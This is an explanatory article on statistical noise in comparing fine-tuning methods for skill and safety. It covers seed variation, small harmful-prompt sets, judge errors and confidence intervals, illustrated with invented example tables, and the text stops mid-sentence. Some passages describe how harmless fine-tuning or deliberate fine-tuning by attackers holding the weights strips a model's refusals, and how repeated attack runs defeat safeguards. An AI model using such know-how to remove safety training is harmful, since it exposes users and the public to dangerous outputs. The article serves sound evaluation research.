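# Statistical noise in comparisons of skill and safety after fine-tuning: training seeds, small sets of harmful prompts and confidence intervals

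## What a skill–safety frontier shows and where chance enters it

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on data for a task or domain. A developer collects some hundreds or thousands of examples, such as school mathematics problems with worked answers, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make similar answers more likely. The model usually gets better at the task, but it often also starts to comply with harmful requests that it refused before, even when the training data contained nothing harmful.

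Researchers have proposed many training methods to keep fine-tuning from lowering safety, and they usually compare them by plotting skill at the task against safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that most of these experiments are run only once for each group of settings because training is expensive. A point on the plot then rests on one training run and a few hundred harmful prompts, and chance affects both.

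### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two chat models for a single pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that drew a response of the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, used far less data, training all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, while its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 69% to 55%. With LoRA, which saves computation by training a small set of added weights and freezing the rest, the rate of harmful answers was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

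Guo and colleagues argue that safety training leaves a model's harmful knowledge in place and teaches it a link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. Harmless fine-tuning disturbs this link. In the fine-tuned model, they could still read a refusal signal in the middle and late layers, but a compliance signal had overtaken it. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal. This is limited evidence for their argument, because everything the earlier layers compute also passes through the final one. Better evidence is that just ten safety examples brought the harmful rate back to zero after the 100-example training.

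A competing explanation is that the harm comes from a few training examples, included by chance, that push the weights directly against safety. When Guo and colleagues picked the 100 examples with the least such conflict, the harmful rate was usually lower than with a random 100, but it still exceeded 52% in every case. How new the material is to the model does seem to matter. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on its own answers and saw much less damage than with human-written answers to the same questions.

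The effect of fine-tuning on the harmful rate varies a lot, and sometimes the rate falls. In *SafeGene*, a June 2026 paper covering five model families and four tasks, fine-tuning raised the average harmful rate only from 32.2% to 39.9%. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen-3-4B's harmful rate dropped from 27.0% to 8.5% after fine-tuning on school mathematics.

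### How safety becomes a number

Fraser and colleagues used a typical scoring procedure. They had the fine-tuned model answer the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a public safety test set with ten requests for each of 44 kinds of harm. A second model, the judge, trained on 2,640 human-labelled examples, then labelled each answer as a fulfilment or a refusal. The harmful-response rate is the number of answers that the judge labels harmful or compliant, divided by the number of requests. A lower rate is safer. Many papers call this the attack success rate.

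Rates from different papers are not directly comparable because the papers count differently. Qi and colleagues used 330 requests and a judge that graded answers from 1 to 5, and counted only answers graded 5. Test sets also tend to be small. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that they usually contain 100 to 500 prompts, and cite evaluations that used as few as 40.

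### Two methods at four settings

The other axis is the skill score, the model's accuracy on the task the developer fine-tuned it for. Both scores depend on the training settings. An important one is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step shifts the weights. In experiments on three models and seven tasks, *DataRx* (2026) found that the higher of two learning rates generally gave better task accuracy, and Qi and colleagues found that higher rates generally harmed safety more. A method can therefore produce a range of results, and a fair assessment requires testing it at several settings.

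In this invented example, a team compares ordinary fine-tuning (method A) with fine-tuning that adds some protection for refusals (method B). The team trains one model with each method at each of four learning rates, numbered from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest), and scores all eight models on the same 500 task questions and the same 300 harmful prompts.

| Point | Skill score | Harmful responses out of 300 | Harmful-response rate |
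| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 60% | 24 | 8% |
| A2 | 66% | 39 | 13% |
| A3 | 70% | 54 | 18% |
| A4 | 69% | 75 | 25% |
| B1 | 58% | 15 | 5% |
| B2 | 65% | 24 | 8% |
| B3 | 70% | 36 | 12% |
| B4 | 73% | 60 | 20% |

One result dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. A3 dominates A4 because it has more skill and a lower harmful-response rate. A1 and A2 do not dominate each other because A2 is more skilled and A1 is safer, so the choice between them depends on what the developer needs. A method's skill–safety frontier is the set of its results that none of its other results dominate. The frontier for A is A1, A2 and A3, and the frontier for B is all four of its points.

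Researchers who published this plot would probably conclude that B is the better method. B2 matches A1 on safety and beats it on skill, and B3 dominates the remaining points of A, which are A2, A3 and A4. No point of A dominates any point of B.

### From a training run to a plotted point

Take A3, with its skill score of 70% and harmful-response rate of 18%, and follow it from the start.

Training begins with a seed, the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the order of the examples. A second run of method A at setting 3 with a different seed ends with different weights, so the resulting model may truly be safer or less safe than the first. In the case with the widest spread in Fraser and colleagues, five runs that differed only in their seeds scored between 0.73 and 0.82, though the sampling of answers also added some noise to these scores.

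During the run the team saves the weights at several points, called checkpoints, and must pick one to report. The choice can greatly affect the results. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, a variant of LoRA that tries to preserve refusals, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and school mathematics. Across their settings and checkpoints, the most accurate choice had 67.8% accuracy and a 3.2% harmful rate, while the safest had 49.7% accuracy and a 2.5% harmful rate. The scores that guide the choice are noisy, so the checkpoint that looks best does so partly by chance.

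The choice of prompts also introduces chance. The 300 on the team's list stand in for a vast number of harmful requests that people might make, and another list of the same quality would happen to contain more or fewer of the ones that A3 answers. Whether this counts as error depends on what the score is meant to measure. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The second needs a wider interval because it has to allow for which questions landed in the set. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the driving theory test with published questions as a case where only the fixed set matters. Harmful requests are different because people aren't limited to the prompts on the list. The skill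 score also depends partly on chance, through the choice of its 500 task questions.

The model's answers also vary by chance. A language model normally picks each next word partly at random, to a degree set by a number called the temperature, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), verdicts flipped between repeated answers at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Testing only one answer per prompt can also miss rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) counted the requests that drew at least one harmful answer, and the ranking of a Llama and a Qwen model reversed after 1,000 answers per request.

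Finally, the judge mislabels some answers. Random errors partly cancel out, but systematic errors are a bigger problem because they can favour one method and adding prompts does not remove them. After fine-tuning on a multiple-choice science test, Qwen-3-4B tended to answer harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used labelled many of those letters unsafe. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing the style of the answers could add as much as 0.24 to the share of harmful answers that a judge missed.

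A single score combines the effects of all these sources of chance. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports two training runs of the same configuration, each scored on ten prompts. The refusal rate after an attack was 20% in the first run and 40% in the second. This difference of two answers is about as large as several of the gaps between methods in the same paper.

### Standard errors and confidence intervals

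Suppose the team scored the A3 checkpoint many times, using 300 new harmful prompts each time. The scores would vary around a long-run average, and the standard error is the typical distance between a single score and that average. For a rate of 18% on 300 prompts, it is about 2.2 percentage points.

A confidence interval turns this into a range, using a procedure that covers the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. The interval runs from about 14% to 22% for A3 and from about 8% to 16% for B3. The 95% applies to the procedure over many repetitions, since any single interval either contains the true value or misses it.

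What the interval covers depends on which parts of the experiment one imagines repeating. Here, they are drawing the prompts and sampling an answer to each, with the model's weights fixed. The interval therefore accounts for chance in the prompts and the sampled answers, but not in the training seed, because the model was not retrained.

### A safer checkpoint or a safer method

One could ask whether checkpoint B3 is safer than checkpoint A3, or whether method B yields safer models than method A. A company choosing which of two finished models to release needs to answer only the first question. The second matters to anyone who plans to use method B on their own data, with their own seed.

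The team has decent evidence on the first question. The gap is 6 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 11.7 points if the two scores are treated as independent. The interval excludes zero, but barely, so luck in the prompts is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Now suppose the team trains both methods at setting 3 with four more seeds and scores the new models on the same 300 prompts.

| Seed | Method A, harmful-response rate | Method B, harmful-response rate |
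| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (the plotted run) | 18% | 12% |
| 2 | 12% | 16% |
| 3 | 15% | 14% |
| 4 | 13% | 17% |
| 5 | 17% | 11% |
| Average | 15% | 14% |

The 6-point gap has shrunk to 1 point, and with seeds 2 and 4 method A came out safer. The original interval still holds for the first pair of checkpoints, of which B's is probably safer. But that pair included only one training run from each method, and by chance B's run came out safer than usual and A's less safe than usual. Testing more prompts would not have revealed this. With 30,000 prompts and the same two rates, the interval for the gap would narrow to about 0.6 points on either side of 6, but it would still apply only to those two checkpoints.

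Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, compared a method with itself to show how often comparisons of single runs mislead. For each of seven language tasks, they trained the same network 100,000 times with different seeds, split the models at random between two supposed methods, and ran a standard significance test on pairs. Because the methods were identical, a valid test of methods should have found a difference in at most about 5% of pairs, but the test found one in 11% to 34%, depending on the task. It correctly detected that the two models in a pair differed, but this did not mean that the methods differed. The same reasoning applies to refusals in large language models, though the percentages may not, because these were small networks that labelled words in sentences.

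In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction between an artifact, one particular trained model, and the procedure that made it. They retrained the language model BERT 25 times so that other researchers could test claims about the procedure.

A study can also make the opposite mistake and repeat only the training. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) reports the mean and standard deviation of its fine-tuned models' scores over three seeds, which shows how much the scores vary with retraining. But if the prompts are the same for every seed, the standard deviation leaves out variation from the choice of prompts, an omission that Wang criticises in earlier work on noise. *ShallowDefend* (2026) gives 95% intervals for the sampling noise in its safety scores, from an evaluation with 3,738 dialogues, but intervals of that kind cannot show what another training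 run would have produced. A claim that a method yields safer models, on harmful requests in general, has to allow for variation from both training and the choice of prompts.

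## How much safety changes when only the training seed changes

To measure how much results vary between training runs, Fraser and colleagues repeatedly trained two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, on harmless data. They trained each model on Alpaca and on Dolly, another public collection of instructions and answers. Each dataset had 14,624 examples, and neither contained safety-related questions.

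They ran LoRA training five times with different seeds for each of the four pairings of model and data. Each run lasted five epochs (passes over the data), and they saved a checkpoint after each epoch, for a total of 100. Every checkpoint answered the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts at temperature 0 and again at 0.7. The differences between runs at temperature 0 come from the seed, and at 0.7 the random choice of words adds to them.

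Every fine-tuned model was less safe than the model it started from. The amount of damage varied, most widely for Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs, which produced the 73% to 82% range mentioned earlier. One run per model would have been enough to show that this fine-tuning lowers safety, but could easily have given the wrong answer about smaller effects. For example, the Llama models had a higher average harmful rate at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges over the five seeds overlapped so much that a team with only one fine-tuned model might have concluded otherwise.

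By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini became safer after fine-tuning on the same data. Fraser and colleagues attribute this to extra safeguards in OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

### From a range to a standard deviation

The range from the lowest run to the highest tends to grow as runs are added, so ranges from studies with different numbers of runs are not comparable. The standard deviation does not have this problem. If scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the range of five runs averages 2.33 standard deviations. Dividing Fraser and colleagues' 9-point range by 2.33 gives a between-run standard deviation of about 3.9 points. In the invented example, where method A's five runs at setting 3 ranged from 12% to 18%, the same method gives 2.6 points, close to the 2.5 calculated directly.

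With a standard deviation of 3.9 points across seeds, the difference between two runs of the same method would have a standard deviation of 5.5 points (3.9 times the square root of 2). About a third of such pairs would differ by more than 5.5 points. Many published gaps between methods are no larger than that, so a change of seed alone could produce them.

But 3.9 points is probably too high for a typical case, because it comes from the most extreme result in the study. The study scored 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch at two temperatures each, so 9 points is the widest of 40 ranges. If all 40 were independent and had the same true standard deviation, the widest would average about 4.4 standard deviations, and 9 points would imply a standard deviation of only 2.0 points. They are not independent, since the five epochs come from the same runs. Counting only the four pairings of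 model and dataset as independent gives a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The typical standard deviation may therefore be 2 to 3 points, although Llama trained on Dolly could really be less stable than the rest.

Sampling answers also inflates the standard deviation of 3.9 points, because the extreme case seems to come from the tests at temperature 0.7. With one answer to each of 440 prompts, sampling alone produces a standard deviation of at most 2 points at these rates. If it produced the full 2 points, subtracting its variance would lower the standard deviation from 3.9 to 3.3 points.

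Five runs also give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate with five runs, and about 0.5 to 6.3 times with three. Every "plus or minus" figure based on three seeds is this uncertain, including those below.

### Seeds compared with data and pretraining

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) report a similar figure from a much larger experiment in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, which compared 150 models of 1 billion parameters each. They began with 25 data recipes, or ways of assembling the text for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each recipe they took three pretraining runs with different seeds, giving 75 base models. They then trained each base model twice to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, changing only the order of the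 examples (the post-training seed).

Each model gave 20 answers to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text designed to get around refusals. Chang and colleagues then split the variance in how often the models failed to refuse:

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% | 3.5 points |
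| Pretraining run within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% | 2.7 points |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% | 2.1 points |

The intervals are too wide to rank the three sources, and the shares also depend on the judge. With a different judge model, the data recipe's share fell from the largest of the three to the smallest, at 23%. The standard deviation for the post-training seed changed little, from 2.1 to 1.8 points. It is more useful for planning an experiment, because the seed's share depends as much on how different the 25 recipes were as on the seed itself.

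The 2.1 points may not apply directly to fine-tuning for a task. Chang and colleagues varied the seed of the training that teaches a model to refuse, while Fraser and colleagues varied the seed of later training that weakens refusals. Nobody has shown that safety varies by the same amount in both cases. The estimates do roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring given how different the prompts, judges and training were.

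Variation from pretraining matters when a researcher claims that a method works on models of a certain kind, and more fine-tuning seeds will not remove it. A company that fine-tunes one particular downloaded model can ignore this variation because its base model is fixed. In Chang and colleagues' data, estimating a recipe's average failure rate from one base model with four post-training seeds gave a standard error of 2.9 points. Using two base models with one seed each gave a slightly lower standard error of 2.4 points with half as many post-training runs, though the intervals for these two figures overlap.

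The post-training seed had very little effect on which prompts a model failed. Chang and colleagues calculated each model's failure rate on every prompt and correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for the noise of having only 20 answers per prompt. The correlation was 0.984 for two models from the same pretraining run with different post-training seeds, 0.811 for models from different pretraining runs of the same recipe, and 0.779 for models from different recipes.

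Small shifts can still change a result that depends on a cut-off or on which item ranks first. When one model failed a prompt at least nine times in ten, its counterpart with a different post-training seed also did so in only 75% of cases. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates remained the most effective in 67% of model pairs with different post-training seeds and in 27% of pairs with different pretraining runs.

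Because of the high correlation, extra seeds also cannot make up for a set of prompts that happens to be unrepresentative. Five runs scored on the same 300 prompts will tend to fail on the same ones, so they give much less information than 1,500 independent tests.

### The spread differs between methods

Sometimes changing the seed hardly affects safety. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to refuse by having it defend itself against a second model that kept inventing new attacks. The paper compared this method, also called DACE, with MAGIC, an earlier method of the same type, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three seeds for each. The first four rows below show harmful-response rates on sets of jailbreak prompts. The last three measure the quality of ordinary answers, instruction following, and willingness to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous.

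| Test | Gap between means, in points | Standard deviation, MAGIC | Standard deviation, DACE | Gap divided by the larger standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildJailBreak | 12.83 | 1.55 | 0.70 | 8.3 |
| DAN | 4.01 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 10.3 |
| HarmBench | 2.90 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 3.9 |
| WildGuardTest | 2.35 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 3.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 2.78 | 1.12 | 0.68 | 2.5 |
| IFEval | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.2 |
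| XSTest compliance | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.1 |

On all four safety tests, every DACE run was safer than every MAGIC run, so comparing any single run of each method would have given the right order. Yu and colleagues correctly treat the gaps on IFEval and XSTest as noise and claim only that DACE does no harm there. They slightly overstate the safety result when they call the main margins one to two orders of magnitude larger than the seed spread. The margins are 3 to 10 times the larger standard deviation, which is the comparison they say they make.

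These small spreads may not be typical. Several of the harmful rates are close to zero, which leaves little room for variation. The same judge also scored the seeds and supplied the reward during training. Under two independent judges, DACE's rate on WildJailBreak was about 26%, compared with 7% under the training judge, and Yu and colleagues do not report the variation between seeds under those two judges. They reran MAGIC themselves for two of its three runs, and their results for other models come from one run each.

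*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares methods meant to keep a released model safe when someone fine-tunes it to be harmful. Its main results came from one seed. BECON usually did better than an older method, RepNoise, but RepNoise had the lower harmful score in two attack settings, one with 20 epochs of training and one with a particular learning rate. The paper then tested both methods with three seeds in those two settings. The standard deviations across seeds were 1.66 and 0.79 for BECON, and 14.84 and 20.06 for RepNoise. In both settings, RepNoise had the lower harmful score with the seed used for the main results, but the higher score with each of the other two.

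The reversal does not prove that BECON is better. At 20 epochs the average scores were 25.55 for BECON and 32.33 for RepNoise, a gap of 6.8 points with a standard error of about 8.6. At the other setting the averages were almost equal. The reruns also covered only the settings where RepNoise had come out ahead, so BECON's wins elsewhere still come from a single seed. With a method this unstable, any of those results might change too.

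The standard deviation across seeds for one training method can be a badly wrong estimate for another, even on the same model and test. It can also differ between scores of the same model. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for three versions of a training method on Qwen3-8B. Across 12 epochs, the largest difference between seeds was 2.3 points in the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests, but 8.0 points in the rate of wrongful refusals of harmless requests. A team that measures seed variation only in unsafe answers could miss much larger variation in refusals of harmless requests.

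### The average run and the worst run

Averaging over seeds can hide the runs in which a safeguard fails. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that repeating an evaluation over five seeds was enough to overturn the claims made for two safeguards, one of which was RepNoise. The safeguards were meant to withstand deliberate fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals. An attacker who has the weights can train several times, test the results and keep the most harmful model, so the attack succeeds if the safeguard fails in even one of those runs.

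Qi, Wei and colleagues separate this worst-case question from the average-case question of whether an ordinary user will remove the safeguards by accident. The mean over seeds suits the average-case question. If a thousand developers each fine-tune a model once on their own harmless data, the mean harmful-response rate predicts how their models will behave as a group. The spread still matters to each developer, who gets only one run. A developer might well prefer a method whose harmful-response rate averages 10% and varies little to one that averages 9% but sometimes reaches 30%, particularly if they can't test the finished model properly.

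For a claim about attackers, the chance that a run breaks the safeguard is more informative than the mean across seeds. If one run in ten breaks it, an attacker who tries five seeds has a 41% chance of at least one success, and one who tries 20 has an 88% chance. An evaluation with a single seed would miss the problem nine times out of ten.

If a method is summarized by its worst observed run, the result depends on how many runs there were, because more runs of the same method give more chances of an extreme one. The table shows what to expect if a method's harmful-response rates are normally distributed across runs, with a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of 3 points.

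| Number of runs | Expected range, in standard deviations | Expected worst rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.13 | 16.7% |
| 3 | 1.69 | 17.5% |
| 5 | 2.33 | 18.5% |
| 10 | 3.08 | 19.6% |
| 20 | 3.73 | 20.6% |
| 100 | 5.02 | 22.5% |

If one team reports the worst of three runs and another the worst of 20, the second team's method will look about 3 points worse even when the two methods are identical. A team that wants its method to look safe in the worst case could run fewer seeds. Worst cases are therefore comparable only when the number of runs is the same. Teams can instead report the share of runs that exceed a stated limit, such as a harmful-response rate of 20%. More runs make that share more precise but don't raise or lower it on average.

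The worst run's safety score is partly due to bad luck in measurement. Among several runs of similar safety, the worst score tends to come from a run whose sampled answers happened to turn out badly. Retesting that run with newly sampled answers shows how much of the result remains.

### Seed variation in the skill score

Skill scores also change with the seed, and the size of that change varies widely too. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa-large on 13 language tasks with five seeds each. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.07 points for judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and 18.22 points for one version of a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy tended to vary more on tasks with less training data, but the relationship was weak. RoBERTa-large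 is a small, older model that classifies text and does not write answers, so these figures show how much tasks can differ but are a poor guide to the spread in a current chat model.

Evidence from newer models is scattered. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models by reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers), gives a between-run standard deviation of about 5 points, so confirming a gain of a few points takes many runs. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found much less variation when a model of 1.7 billion parameters learned from a larger one. The new method beat the standard one by about 7 points in each of three runs, far more than the variation between seeds. The results were stable partly because the scoring averaged up to 32 answers per problem. The paper uses single runs for most of its other comparisons because this one varied so little,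 which assumes that the others are equally stable.

Skill and safety scores may also vary together across seeds. If seeds that give more skill tend to give less safety, repeated runs will scatter along a sloping line on a skill–safety plot, and separate error bars for the two scores won't show this. Fraser and colleagues measured harmfulness but not skill, so their runs can't show whether the two are related. Yu and colleagues report both for the same three seeds. Of the DACE runs, the safest on WildJailBreak also scored highest on one of the IFEval measures, while the safest of the MAGIC runs scored lowest. Three runs per method are far too few to establish either pattern.

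### Models above 8 billion parameters

There is very little evidence for larger models. All the results above come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, except those for GPT-4o-mini, whose size OpenAI has not published. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that the main reason is cost, which affects even small experiments. Fraser and colleagues paid $17.42 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini once on Alpaca and $37.95 on Dolly, and repeated only the Alpaca run with different seeds. Repeating pretraining is far more expensive. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip.

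The best evidence on larger models concerns a different kind of harm. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested whether fine-tuning models to write insecure code would make them express harmful attitudes on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, using two seeds for each. They scored each model's completions of 240 unfinished sentences from 0 to 10 for acceptability and compared the scores with those of a copy trained on secure code.

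Two models got significantly worse with both seeds, and three did so with only one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between the insecure and secure versions was 0.99 points with one seed and 2.06 with the other, and only the second was significant. This split in significance does not by itself prove that the seeds differed, because two similar results can fall on either side of the threshold. The size of some differences is stronger evidence, as with DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, where the gap was 3.06 points with one seed and 4.42 with the other.

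The seed also affected when damage appeared. Qwen3-235B showed no significant damage up to step 24 of 40 with one seed, but only up to step 12 with the other. A team that reused a safe stopping point from one run in the next could have ended up with a damaged model.

These results make it unlikely that seed variation disappears in large models. They can't be used to estimate how much refusals vary, because Schreiber and Goldstein did not measure refusals and two seeds are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. A team comparing methods on a 70-billion-parameter model has no reliable published figure for how much the harmful-response rate varies between seeds and would have to measure it.

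## How precisely a few hundred prompts measure safety

A team has to retrain a model to measure variation between seeds, but it needs only one test to calculate the error due to the choice of prompts. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives harmful responses to 26 of the 440 prompts in SORRY-Bench, a rate of 5.9%.

### The standard error and the Wilson interval

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the standard error by treating test questions as random draws from a larger population. Score each harmful response as 1 and each safe response as 0. If the true rate is p, one score has a variance of p(1 − p). With n independent prompts the variances add up, so the total number of harmful responses has a variance of np(1 − p). The rate is that total divided by n, which divides the variance by n². Taking the square root gives:

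standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 26 harmful responses to 440 prompts, this is 1.1 percentage points. Halving it would take four times as many prompts.

The usual 95% interval, called the normal approximation, extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate, which here gives 3.7% to 8.1%. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a roughly bell-shaped distribution. It also calculates the standard error from the observed rate, because the true rate is unknown. That matters because the standard error would be 0.9 points at a true rate of 4.1% but 1.3 points at 8.5%.

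The Wilson interval calculates a separate standard error for every candidate true rate. It keeps the candidates for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. A true rate of 8.5% only just qualifies, since 1.96 times 1.3 points is about 2.6 points, the distance down to 5.9%. At the other end, 4.1% only just qualifies. The Wilson interval is therefore 4.1% to 8.5%, and it extends further above the observed rate than below it. With z = 1.96, the formula is:

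(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate. The table applies the formula to four sizes of test set: 100 prompts, SORRY-Bench's 440, the 520 in AdvBench (another public set), and the 1,840 that Vishnubhotla and colleagues combined from four sets. The widths in brackets are in percentage points.

| Prompts | Observed rate 2% | Observed rate 10% | Observed rate 50% |
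| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.6% to 7.0% (6.5) | 5.5% to 17.4% (11.9) | 40.4% to 59.6% (19.2) |
| 440 | 1.0% to 3.8% (2.7) | 7.5% to 13.2% (5.6) | 45.3% to 54.7% (9.3) |
| 520 | 1.1% to 3.6% (2.5) | 7.7% to 12.9% (5.2) | 45.7% to 54.3% (8.6) |
| 1,840 | 1.5% to 2.7% (1.3) | 8.7% to 11.5% (2.7) | 47.7% to 52.3% (4.6) |

Low rates have narrower intervals in percentage points but are less precise relative to their size. If 2 of 100 prompts get harmful responses, the top of the interval is more than ten times the bottom.

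### No harmful responses at all

If a model gives no harmful responses to 100 prompts, the normal approximation produces a standard error of zero and a confidence interval from 0% to 0%. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) points out that this interval implies certainty only because the sample happened to contain no harmful responses.

When a model gives no harmful responses in a test, a direct calculation gives an upper limit on its true rate of harmful responses. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of 100 safe responses in a row would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or 4.8%. A clean result on 100 prompts is therefore compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate of about 3%. In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of prompts, which gives 1% for 300 prompts and 0.7% for 440. A team would need about 3,000 prompts with no harmful responses to support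 a claim that the rate is below 0.1%.

This limit is one-sided, meaning that it bounds the rate only from above. The two-sided Wilson interval for 0 of 100 has a slightly higher upper limit, 3.7%. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a test of the advice that language models give, reports a two-sided limit of this kind for a model that had none of the failures in question in 65 responses. The upper limit was 5.6%.

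### Why the normal approximation fails

The normal approximation has problems even at rates slightly above zero. With one to three harmful responses in a set of 100 or more prompts, the lower limit of its interval is negative. When the true rate is 2%, the nominal 95% interval from 100 prompts contains that rate only 87% of the time, compared with 95% for the Wilson interval. It misses the true rate whenever a test set produces no harmful response, which happens 13% of the time.

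*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the problem more broadly by drawing 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1 and simulating 200 tests for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results to estimate how much the score varies, also fell short. If all 100 responses are safe, every resample is also entirely safe, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty.

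They recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Bayesian calculation first treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the data. This gives a beta distribution with parameters 1 plus the number of harmful responses and 1 plus the number of safe ones, and the interval is its middle 95%. A third option, the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses exact binomial probabilities. It guarantees at least 95% coverage but is often wider than necessary.

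| Method | 26 of 440 | 2 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal approximation | 3.7% to 8.1% | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 4.1% to 8.5% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| Bayesian | 4.1% to 8.5% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0% to 3.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 3.9% to 8.5% | 0.2% to 7.0% | 0% to 3.6% |

Miller recommends the normal approximation, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that it works well enough on tests with thousands of questions. But they argue that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse on large tests, and that nobody can easily tell in advance how large a test must be for the approximation to work. Bayesian intervals do depend on a starting assumption. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated models whose true rates clustered around 17%, their Bayesian intervals were too wide on the smallest tests, but the problem faded quickly as questions were added.

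Later work mostly supports them. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) ran simulations with 10 to 250 texts and found that the normal approximation and the basic bootstrap were the least accurate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also warns against the bootstrap for small tests. However, it found that the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues for comparing two models on the same questions gets worse beyond about 125 questions. This does not affect the intervals for a single rate in the table.

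The Wilson interval is a good default because it works at every sample size and needs no starting assumption about the rate. For 26 of 440, it differs from the normal approximation by only 0.4 points at each end. Every formula so far also assumes that the prompts are independent, and if they aren't, the effect can be much larger than that of the choice of interval.

### Prompts that fail together

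SORRY-Bench has ten prompts in each harm category. If a model has become less likely to refuse requests about fraud, it may fail several of the fraud prompts together. Each failure after the first then adds less information than a failure in an unrelated category would.

The size of this effect depends on the correlation ρ between two prompts in the same category. With m prompts per category, the variance of the rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what the simple formula gives. For ten prompts per category and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the 440 prompts give only as much precision as about 157 independent ones (440/2.8). The equivalent number would be 303 for a correlation of 0.05 and 80 for 0.5.

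A correlation of 0.2 could mean, for example, that the 26 harmful responses fall into 13 of the 44 categories, with five in each of two categories, four in another, three in another and one in each of the other nine. At this correlation, the standard error rises from 1.1 to 1.9 points, and the Wilson interval, calculated with 157 effective prompts, widens from 4.1%–8.5% to 3.2%–10.8%.

A team can calculate this from its own results. Miller's clustered standard error adds a correction to the ordinary variance. For every pair of prompts in the same category, the team multiplies the two scores' differences from the average score. The correction is the sum of these products, counting each pair in both orders, divided by n². Pairs that fail together raise the standard error, and pairs with different outcomes lower it. If the 26 harmful responses fell in 26 different categories, the clustered standard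 error would be only 0.7 points.

In real tests the correction ranges from small to very large. Miller compared the two standard errors on three skill tests:

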